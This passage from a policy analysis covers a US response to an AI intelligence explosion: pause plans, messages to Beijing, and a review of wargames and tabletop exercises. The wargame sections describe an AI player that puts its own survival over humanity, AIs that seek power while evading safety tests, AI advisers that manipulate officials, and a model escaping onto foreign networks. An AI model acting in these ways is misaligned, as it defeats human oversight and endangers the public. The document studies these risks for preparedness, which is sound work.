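Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. According to Hamamoto, people who worked on the same scenario put the risk of an AI takeover under Plan C at anywhere from about 20 to 70 percent. Given that disagreement, no president should treat a single value of *p* or *s* as reliable.

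Plan A's four principles are to buy time, make AI research transparent, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep progress reversible. To make progress reversible, the plan would in effect arrange for deterrence by sabotage, with each side building its new data centers where the other could destroy them without killing many people. America might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, both would lose the computing power they had added since signing it, so neither could restart the race much faster than before.

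Alexander (2026) argues in *Introducing Plan A* that China could plausibly accept the plan because it shares American fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would help it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, sees this benefit to China as the plan's main weakness. The terms that would attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. The objection is strong, and Washington would probably accept terms that attract Beijing only if it feared its own labs' AI more than China's.

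Others think Plan A would not slow things down enough. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who prefers the global halt. Soares expects humans and AI systems working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers and then press ahead. According to Plan A, a halt might be better but would probably collapse within about a decade, with less safety research done by then. Alexander also thinks the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal collapses, and points out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years.

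Mowshowitz thinks the strongest objection to Plan A is, in some ways, doubt that superintelligence is coming soon, and he accepts that anyone who has this doubt should oppose the plan. A confirmed intelligence explosion would weaken the objection considerably. But it would also leave little time to start the plan, since Alexander expects the equipment for monitoring data centers to take one or two years to prepare.

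A president with only days to act could order a two-week pause before choosing among the five plans. The pause could lead into Plan A, B, C or S, and would rule out only uninterrupted racing. AI Futures Project now thinks it may be best to start with domestic limits and seek an international deal afterward, and believes the US government could impose such limits with little preparation.

### The arguments for racing and for slowing

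The case for racing is strongest if China will keep developing AI regardless of what the United States does. A pause would then give up some of America's lead without making China's AI any safer. A large lead could also let an American lab slow down later, when the models would be more dangerous and more useful for safety research. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a US congressional commission called in 2024 for a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

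Racing might make war less likely. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could increase strategic stability. A faster transition would shorten the uncertain period in which each side must guess what the other is about to gain. But a rival may have the most reason to attack in the last weeks of a race, and a government that rushed through those weeks would have less time to reassure others.

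The plan to race now and slow down later also depends on leaders stopping when the lead is most valuable. AI 2027's race ending shows how they might keep finding reasons not to. An American slowdown may also slow China, since Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress. His argument is persuasive for labs that learn from American models or steal American methods, but a Chinese lab with its own intelligence explosion would no longer need either.

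The best argument for slowing down is that a country doesn't win by building an AI it can't control. If the newest model is misaligned, adding chips brings disaster closer, even if the lab is American. A supporter of racing can fairly reply that a unilateral pause might only change which country loses control, and that a few weeks may be too short to make the model safe.

That reply is much stronger against a long pause than a short one. If the lead is around five months, it is reasonable to pause for two weeks to find out whether the model is misaligned. If the lead is two months or less, the government might halt only the newest model for a few days and immediately ask Beijing for a matching pause. In both cases it should secure the weights first.

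Officials could prepare orders for pooling data centers during the pause, but should not carry them out until independent experts have examined the model. They would have a good case for acceleration if the experts found no sign of misalignment, the lab could monitor the model reliably, and intelligence reports showed that the rival's research was also speeding up rapidly. Even then, the lab could use some of the extra chips for safety research and monitoring.

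## Communicating with Beijing during the crisis

A president who wants a matching pause from China has to tell Beijing something, and so must decide whether to disclose the intelligence explosion, what to say about it, who should deliver the message, when to deliver it, and what to ask for in return.

### Channels and their record

The fastest channel is direct contact between the two leaders. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that with the two of them in charge, "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

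Past crises give less reason for confidence. In May 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin to apologize, and Jiang did not take the call for about a week. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, which landed on Hainan. Chinese officials did not answer American officials' calls for hours, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

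The US and Chinese defense ministries opened a direct line in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that hotlines to Beijing had rung for hours in an empty room. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defense secretary asked for a call and Beijing refused.

Better equipment would not have fixed this, because Chinese officials often can't respond until the top leadership has settled on a position, and Beijing sometimes cuts contact to show anger, as it did with several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Calls have worked better between people who already knew each other. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley phoned his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not about to attack, and both calls got through. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before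 the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to be talking regularly before they have to use an emergency line.

The official AI channel is new and mostly unbuilt. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on September 20, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) says the first round of AI talks was part of that week's trade negotiations. Days later, both governments announced a continuing AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

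Nobody has said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out on November 17. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists other questions the two sides still had to settle: what counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do about a country that fails to report one. They planned to discuss the specifics in November, and on November 24 Caixin still described that session as due later in the month.

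The Shenzhen meeting did produce an understanding about weapons. Bessent said afterward that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The understanding would not cover a company's research.

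Unofficial dialogues have been more substantive. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Participants can't speak for their governments and might leak a warning. But they could explain technical evidence to Chinese officials who distrust American officials, so a government should decide in advance which participants it would call.

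### Whether to tell China

Telling Beijing could prevent a panicked response if Chinese intelligence had noticed the tighter security and mistaken the lab for a weapons program. But it would also confirm that the lab was ahead, and might prompt China to steal the model or sabotage the lab while it still could.

Whether to tell Beijing depends largely on how likely China is to find out anyway. Suppose an honest message has a 20 percent chance of provoking theft or sabotage, and that the chance is 50 percent if China discovers the secret itself, because concealment looks hostile. Silence is then riskier if the chance of discovery is above 40 percent. The inputs are guesses, but a government that has to assume a rival already has someone inside the lab should probably put the chance of discovery higher than that.

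Beijing may also disbelieve the message, because a country that is secretly racing would announce a pause too, hoping to get its rival to stop. Suppose Beijing initially thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the United States will really pause. Suppose also that a government that intends to pause would always announce it, and that a racing one would falsely announce a pause 80 percent of the time. The announcement should then raise Beijing's estimate to only about 45 percent.

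### Timing, route and request

The president should have the weights secured and the newest model halted before telling anyone in Beijing. An earlier message would give thieves a reason to hurry while the model was still poorly protected.

If the American lead is around five months or more, it makes sense to wait for the second assessment team before warning Beijing, since a false alarm would make Beijing less likely to believe the next warning. If the lead is two months or less, Washington should request a matching pause at the same time as the initial halt and admit that the check is unfinished. If a model has escaped, Washington should warn Beijing within hours, whatever the size of the lead, because copies may be running on Chinese chips that only China can switch off.

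Trump should call Xi, and officials should simultaneously send the same text through the incident channel, the defense line and the embassy, because a warning can reach a government without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, although Norway had given notice weeks earlier. The alarm reached President Yeltsin before the radar showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

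A warning sent only through the trade negotiators might look like a bargaining move, so technical experts should join the first call. If Xi doesn't answer, the ambassador should deliver the warning by hand, and the government should go ahead with the pause without waiting for a reply.

The government should ask Beijing for steps it could take within a day, such as stopping similar work for a fixed period and naming a technical contact. Beijing has the domestic powers to do both. The message should leave out the lab's methods and exactly how much AI is speeding up its research, because those details would help a competitor and wouldn't make the pause more credible.

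### Two sample messages

The first message announces a pause.

> This morning the United States ordered an American company to stop training its most advanced AI models and to stop using its newest one. The order lasts 14 days. We acted because AI is speeding up the company's research so much that we cannot test the results fast enough. We have no evidence that any model has escaped. Our military has no access to the newest model. We ask China to stop comparable work for the same 14 days, and we propose a call between technical experts within 24 hours.

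An American official might find this reassuring. A suspicious reader in Beijing could take it quite differently:

- "An American company" leaves every other American lab free to continue. The request could be a trick to stop China while a second lab races ahead.
- "Faster than we can test" sounds like a boast about a large lead, and "14 days" tells an attacker how long the opportunity will last.
- "Our military has no access" may be false. The National Security Agency, which examines unreleased models, is part of the Defense Department. If Chinese intelligence knows that, it will doubt the rest of the message.
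- "Comparable work" has no agreed meaning, so each side could later accuse the other of cheating.

A better version would name every lab under orders, list the activities that have stopped, and say which government testers can use the model and for what.

The second message announces a loss of control.

> Copies of an experimental American AI system are running outside its developer's control, on computers in at least three countries and possibly in China. The system is skilled at breaking into networks. No American agency directed it to do this. We are shutting down every copy we find. We attach technical details that will help you recognize it. Please disconnect any copy you find and do not run it. We will send an update every six hours.

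The greatest danger is that Beijing takes the warning as a cover story for a cyberattack. A government that had launched one would also blame a runaway system, and the warning might arrive just as Chinese networks started to fail. Chinese officials might suspect that the file attached to the warning contained spyware. They would also learn from a request not to run the model that one of America's most valuable secrets could be on a Chinese server.

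Washington could reduce these risks by sending the technical details as printed text and giving the same warning to other affected countries. It should also say whether the system has accessed any military network. If the message doesn't mention nuclear command systems, Chinese officers may assume the system has accessed them.

Either message could be misread in translation. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' September announcements, in which the White House set up a channel for "SI incidents" and China's State Council set up one for "AI incidents". A Chinese translator could take "an SI incident" to mean that the United States had built a superintelligence and lost control of it. Officials should write "AI" and agree on the Chinese text beforehand.

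### Making a promise to slow down credible

Beijing would learn more from an offer that a cheating government would be afraid to make. In the earlier example, suppose the United States also invited Chinese inspectors, which an honest government would always do but one that was secretly racing would risk only 10 percent of the time. Beijing's estimate of the chance that the United States is being honest should then rise from 40 to 87 percent.

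The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) gives the fullest account of what inspectors might check. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. The four authors, who work at MIRI, estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

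The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a run uses. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

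These limits work well together for large training runs. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. A lab with 100,000 H100s could reach the upper one in less than six hours, so weekly inspections could miss an entire forbidden run. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring that is built into them.

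The draft is less suited to an intelligence explosion that has already begun. It is meant to stop AI progress before AI can automate AI research, and it warns that rapid feedback loops would make a deal harder to monitor. AI researchers could look for better algorithms in many small experiments, each below the lower threshold. The draft also restricts such research, but checks it partly through interviews and whistleblowers, which take time to organize.

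| Promise | What the other side could check in days | What needs months | What needs years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Declared totals at a few large sites, compared with satellite images and power use | Sales records, and searches for undeclared sites | Tracking of every new chip from the factory |
| Data center inspection | Visits to a few named sites, with power meters outside the computer halls | Resident inspectors at all large sites | Tamper-resistant monitoring inside chips |
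| Limits on training | Whether a site is switched off or its fast cables are unplugged | Whether working chips are training a model or serving customers | Automatic limits built into chips |
| Limits on AI-run research | Very little | Interviews, job records and protection for whistleblowers | Perhaps reliable monitoring, if researchers can develop it |
| Exchange of personnel | A few engineers already in the other country | Permanent teams with agreed access | Working relationships that survive a dispute |

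In the first few days, the most convincing step would be to shut down a large research site completely. Chinese satellites might detect the drop in heat from its cooling equipment, and inspectors could confirm the shutdown with a meter outside the building. Neither check would require access to the lab's models or code. But the lab could continue its work elsewhere.

Chip counts would show how much work could be moved. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing Kokotajlo's 80,000 Hours interview about Plan A, report an estimate that about 99 percent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare. Counting the chips there would still take longer than the first week and wouldn't show what the chips are being used for.

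Exchanging engineers would help each side interpret what it saw. Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he has in mind to that of the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff were in constant contact while their governments kept spying on each other. But a Chinese engineer in an American lab would be a security risk, and the visit might need an export license. The visitors should stay in a room with power and network readings, away from the researchers' screens, and the Commerce Department should prepare any licenses in advance.

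Both sides could also limit what they would lose if the other cheated by pausing for three days at a time and comparing readings before each renewal. If one side secretly kept working at a multiplier of 10, it would gain 30 days of algorithmic progress before the first renewal, compared with 140 days over an unchecked 14-day pause. However, frequent renewals would give each side more chances to walk out.

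### How far to trust signs of Chinese concern

Chinese leaders have given some public signs that they would take a warning seriously. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. The essay says the most advanced models are already showing signs of slipping out of human control and that an intelligence explosion might endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

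Xi told Trump in September that AI must stay under human control (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). At Shenzhen he called for the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

The party uses *Qiushi* to tell officials how to think about policy, so after the journal's essay, an official who passed on an American warning about an intelligence explosion would not be raising a foreign or eccentric idea. Washington could make the warning easier to pass on by using the essay's terms.

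But a country that is behind loses little by calling for caution, especially if caution would slow the leader. The essay doesn't require a Chinese lab to stop anything or authorize a duty officer to answer the phone. Leaders who sincerely fear an intelligence explosion might also decide that the safest course is to reach one before the Americans do. Beijing has similar reasons to doubt Washington. Bessent talks about shared risks but also wants American labs to keep their lead, and the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

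Actions that take effort or risk embarrassment would be better evidence than speeches or essays. China could staff the incident channel around the clock, answer unannounced test calls, and report an embarrassing failure at one of its own labs. The United States could do the same. Until both have, a president should treat the *Qiushi* essay as a good reason to send the message, but should not count on the reply because of it.

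## What tabletop exercises have found

No government has yet had to respond to an intelligence explosion. The closest evidence on how officials would behave comes from tabletop exercises.

### How an exercise works

RAND runs the best-documented series of tabletop exercises on AI, using a method it calls "The Day After". RAND first used the method to study nuclear proliferation and then applied it to attacks on information systems, according to its *Strategic Information Warfare*.

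In the AI version, ten to 16 people meet for two hours, usually playing members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs the group on events set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. The players ask questions, discuss options their fictional staffs have drawn up and recommend a course of action to the president. In a second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players repeat the process. They finish by reviewing their first decisions.

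Notetakers record the discussion. RAND's analysts then compare notes from several runs, looking for the judgments that decisions depended on and the abilities and plans that players wished they had.

Rich Girven of RAND reports that the team ran 52 exercises on nine scenarios in about a year, for more than 1,400 player-hours. At two hours each, the exercises averaged about 13 players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total number of exercises in the hundreds.

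### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of Two Moonshots, the RAND scenario that most resembles the discovery of an intelligence explosion. Players first saw intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had passed a performance threshold it considered AGI, and asked the US government for direct support.

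The players had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company's claim was true. They also disagreed about what would happen if China reached AGI first. Those who thought the first country to do so would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' views on this also affected how seriously they considered options that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

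The players' beliefs about safety also divided them. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back China's AI or speed up America's, while those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

Someone can easily believe both that an early lead would last and that the AI might escape control, which gives them good reasons both to hurry and to stop. A real cabinet would probably include several such people. More intelligence about China would not be enough for them to decide, because they would also need to know whether the American model was safe.

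Players' estimates of how much time they had depended on how they defined AGI. Some definitions require only that a system match people at every intellectual task, while others emphasize how quickly it could become superhuman. A president who asks whether a lab has reached AGI may therefore start an argument about definitions. Asking how fast the lab's research is going and whether it is still speeding up would be more useful.

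Players often suggested helping American labs through investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving them access to sensitive or classified data. The first two measures would do little in a crisis lasting weeks. Players also wanted a framework for the government and AI companies to work together. The report's key takeaways include neither a pause nor a seizure of the company.

The order of events in RAND's scenario may partly explain this. Players heard about a Chinese program before an American company asked for help, so they were already thinking about a race when the request came. A group that started with evidence of a misaligned model might have spent its first hour on how to stop it. RAND could test this by reversing the order in half the runs.

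### Robot Insurgency and the European exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a companion to the Two Moonshots report, describes four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world and taking over factories.

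Players' responses depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its help in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first turn could have ruined the best response in the second.

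The players looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening critical infrastructure's defenses and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised. In all four runs, they wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines but doubted the government could. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI had already spread this widely. That supports cutting a suspect model's network connections before anyone has proved it is misaligned.

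In RAND's European exercises, officials had to respond to the misuse of an AI that their own government had paid for. Shamir and colleagues describe one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a state-backed company, for large-scale cyberattacks. Restricting the company would have meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset.

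The officials had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT themselves and had to depend on what its developer chose to tell them. They spent time debating whether they were in a crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as one. In the second turn, a competitor released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the government lost what leverage it had. The officials also had to decide whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, possibly with adversaries.

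### Games with rivals and an AI player

Players in RAND's exercises are mostly on the same side, whereas Intelligence Rising typically has four teams playing competing governments and technology companies over four or five hours. Its developers drew lessons from 43 games played over four years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that companies generally ended up racing, and often neglected safety internally while emphasizing it to governments. Teams reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI.

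The AI Futures Project adds a player for the AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in a game with about a dozen people, including one playing a president and one representing everyone who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI became more capable at the pace set out in AI 2027. Dice determined the AI's values. It was not malicious, but it would choose its own survival over the good of humanity.

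Humans easily kept control in one other AI Futures game, and the AIs easily won in another. In the first, the US president was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the designers expect a real president to be, and the United States led an international agreement to pause. In the second, the Chinese government was worried and competent, but it had less computing power and influence than the United States and nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and unwilling to negotiate. It also had only about nine months before superintelligence arrived.

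In the China-led game, the labs' safety tests missed that the AI was seeking power, because they mainly looked for flagrant misbehavior. During a power struggle inside an American lab, it mattered a great deal who physically controlled the computers and wrote the AI's instructions. A government planning a seizure should account for this, since it could appoint a new director while someone else still controlled the model. Missile strikes on data centers also destroyed much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan's chip factories more important, because each month's output was now a larger share of what remained.

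The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran an exercise in Washington in April 2025. Players representing American agencies and foreign governments received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading lab. They then saw signs of foreign interference and heard that China might have reached AGI. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one participant, Peter Huang, who found "no plan, no manual" for any of it. Huang also doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover every scenario.

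### What recurs and what happened once

| Finding | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| Governments need a faster way to check technical claims | Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, European exercises |
| Officials lack a ready plan or an agreed threshold for a crisis | Robot Insurgency, European exercises, Institute for Security and Technology |
| Fear of a rival pushes some players toward riskier choices | Two Moonshots, Intelligence Rising |
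| State funding makes it harder to act against a lab | European exercises |
| A pause led by the United States keeps AI under control | One AI Futures game |
| A pause proposed by China fails | One AI Futures game |

Findings that recur deserve more weight, though less than three independent exercises would give them, because RAND ran or helped run several of the exercises with the same method and some of the same researchers. The European exercises are the most useful check on RAND's American exercises, because the players came from other governments and faced a different crisis. Players also asked for better monitoring in Viral Uplift, a RAND scenario about AI and biological threats. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs with 119 participants, who debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

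The exercises offer much less evidence on the five responses a president would have to choose among. Players have considered support for a lab, limits on a model and cooperation with China, but these exercises provide no good evidence on how often officials would order a pause or nationalize a lab. The designers of the AI Futures games decided in advance whether a leader would want a pause, so the games can show how a pause might succeed or fail but not how likely a leader is to want one.

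### How far to trust the results

Robot Insurgency had only 50 players across its four runs. Smith and colleagues counted 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had 11 analysts and one current or former official. RAND looked for people who knew or cared about AI policy and asked invitees to suggest others. The president's advisers may know less about AI than the players did and be more skeptical of its dangers.

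Even if the groups were perfectly chosen, having so few of them would leave a lot of uncertainty. If all four groups in an exercise made the same choice, the share of similar groups that would do so could still be as low as 47 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If all six groups in an exercise did, the share could be as low as 61 percent.

The people who write the scenarios also have views about AI. Smith and colleagues deliberately emphasized loss of control because the harm could be so large. Their funders included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long supported work on AI risk, though RAND gives its donors no say over findings. One purpose of Intelligence Rising is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and its rules begin with something like a race, so the races that follow are weak evidence that real companies would race. AI Futures drew on earlier exercises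 to write AI 2027 and now uses that forecast to set the pace of new ones, so the new games cannot confirm that the forecast is right.

Facilitators can steer a group without meaning to. In RAND's exercises they lead the discussion, and the players start from a prepared list of options. If that list omits a pause, a player has to propose and defend one within a few minutes. RAND also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and options between runs, so differences between groups may not come only from the players. In longer games, a facilitator often has to decide on the spot whether an unusual plan works, and that ruling can determine who wins.

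A human can't play a superhuman AI well, and Adler acknowledged that a real superintelligence would come up with better plans. The games may therefore underestimate an AI's ability to hack or do research. They could also overestimate its ability to persuade, because the AI player sits at the table with people who have all agreed to take part. In the China-led game, AI advisers gained influence by exploiting conflicts between people. Real officials might refuse to listen to them, or might trust them even more after months of good advice.

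Finally, players face no real consequences, such as losing an election, crashing the stock market or having to face a lab's employees. This could make them bolder about both shutting down a company and threatening China. RAND's players usually only advise an absent president, which is much easier than signing an order.

These weaknesses matter most when someone uses exercises to predict a decision, and less when an exercise uncovers a practical gap. If a dozen officials can't work out who would inspect a lab, the government has a problem even if the scenario was far-fetched and the players were unusual.

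### A two-hour exercise for this crisis

Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, reports that OpenAI and other leading labs have run war games on a political backlash against their products. Officials who have never taken part in similar exercises would be at a disadvantage in negotiating with these labs.

A government could run the following exercise with 12 players, a facilitator, a technical expert and two notetakers. The players are:

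- the president, who makes the final decisions
- the national security adviser, who chairs the meeting
- the secretaries of defense, state, commerce and the treasury
- the attorney general and the director of national intelligence
- the head of the government's AI testing center
- the lab's chief executive and its head of safety research
- China's leader, who sits in another room and sees only public news, Chinese intelligence and messages from Washington

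The two lab players get private fact sheets and can choose which facts to share. Nobody plays the AI. Instead, the facilitator hands out a polished report in which the newest model assesses its own safety, and the notetakers record whether anyone relies on it. Before the exercise, the technical expert rolls a die to decide whether the model is misaligned and keeps the result sealed until the end, which stops players from guessing what the designers believe.

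The first ten minutes are for explaining the roles. Each update then gets 30 minutes, and the president uses the last five to write down any orders.

| Start | Update | Decisions to record |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 10 (day 1) | The chief executive tells the president that an unreleased model has made the lab's research ten times faster. A leaked memo says that the lab monitors only part of what the model does. | Who goes to the lab today, which records it must keep, who guards the weights, and what would justify halting the newest model |
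| Minute 40 (day 6) | One assessment team finds that the claim is probably true. Intelligence agencies put a Chinese lab two to five months behind. Nobody can explain a large transfer of data out of the American lab. | Whether to halt the newest model, under what law, which other labs get orders, and what to tell Congress, allies and Beijing |
| Minute 70 (day 13) | A second team confirms the claim, but tests for misalignment are inconclusive. A newspaper has the story. The lab offers closer monitoring if it can carry on, and China's leader replies to Washington or demands an explanation. | Which of the five responses to choose, who checks compliance, when the order ends, and what the president tells the public |

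The facilitator should prepare two versions of the third update, one for players who stopped the lab and one for players who let it continue. At an AI research multiplier of 10, a lab that continued would make about four months' worth of algorithmic progress between day 1 and day 13, so players who let it continue should face a stronger model than the one in their first briefing.

Before each discussion, every player should privately write down the probability that the intelligence explosion is real and the response they prefer. Comparing these notes with the final decision shows whether the group changed its mind because of evidence or because the president spoke first. A second group could get the intelligence about China on day 1 instead of day 6, to test how much the order of the news affects its choices.

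The last 20 minutes are for opening the sealed answer and reviewing the decisions. The group should judge its choices by what it knew at the time, because a lucky guess is no sign of preparation. Several things would suggest that the team isn't ready for a real crisis:

- Nobody can name the experts who would enter the lab that day, or confirm that they have security clearances.
- The group spends most of the first turn debating whether this is an emergency.
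- The attorney general can't name a law that supports the president's order, or doesn't know whether that law is still in force.
- The president orders a "pause" without specifying which activities must stop, who will check or when it ends.
- The lab's chief executive answers nearly every technical question, and nobody asks the lab's head of safety research.
- Someone warns Beijing before anyone has secured the weights, or nobody knows how to reach the right person there.
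- The players treat the model's report on itself as independent evidence.

Each gap needs a deadline and a named official to fix it. After the deadline, a different group should repeat the exercise. Officials can test some fixes without a meeting. For example, a duty officer could call every lab's emergency contact at 3 a.m. to see who answers.
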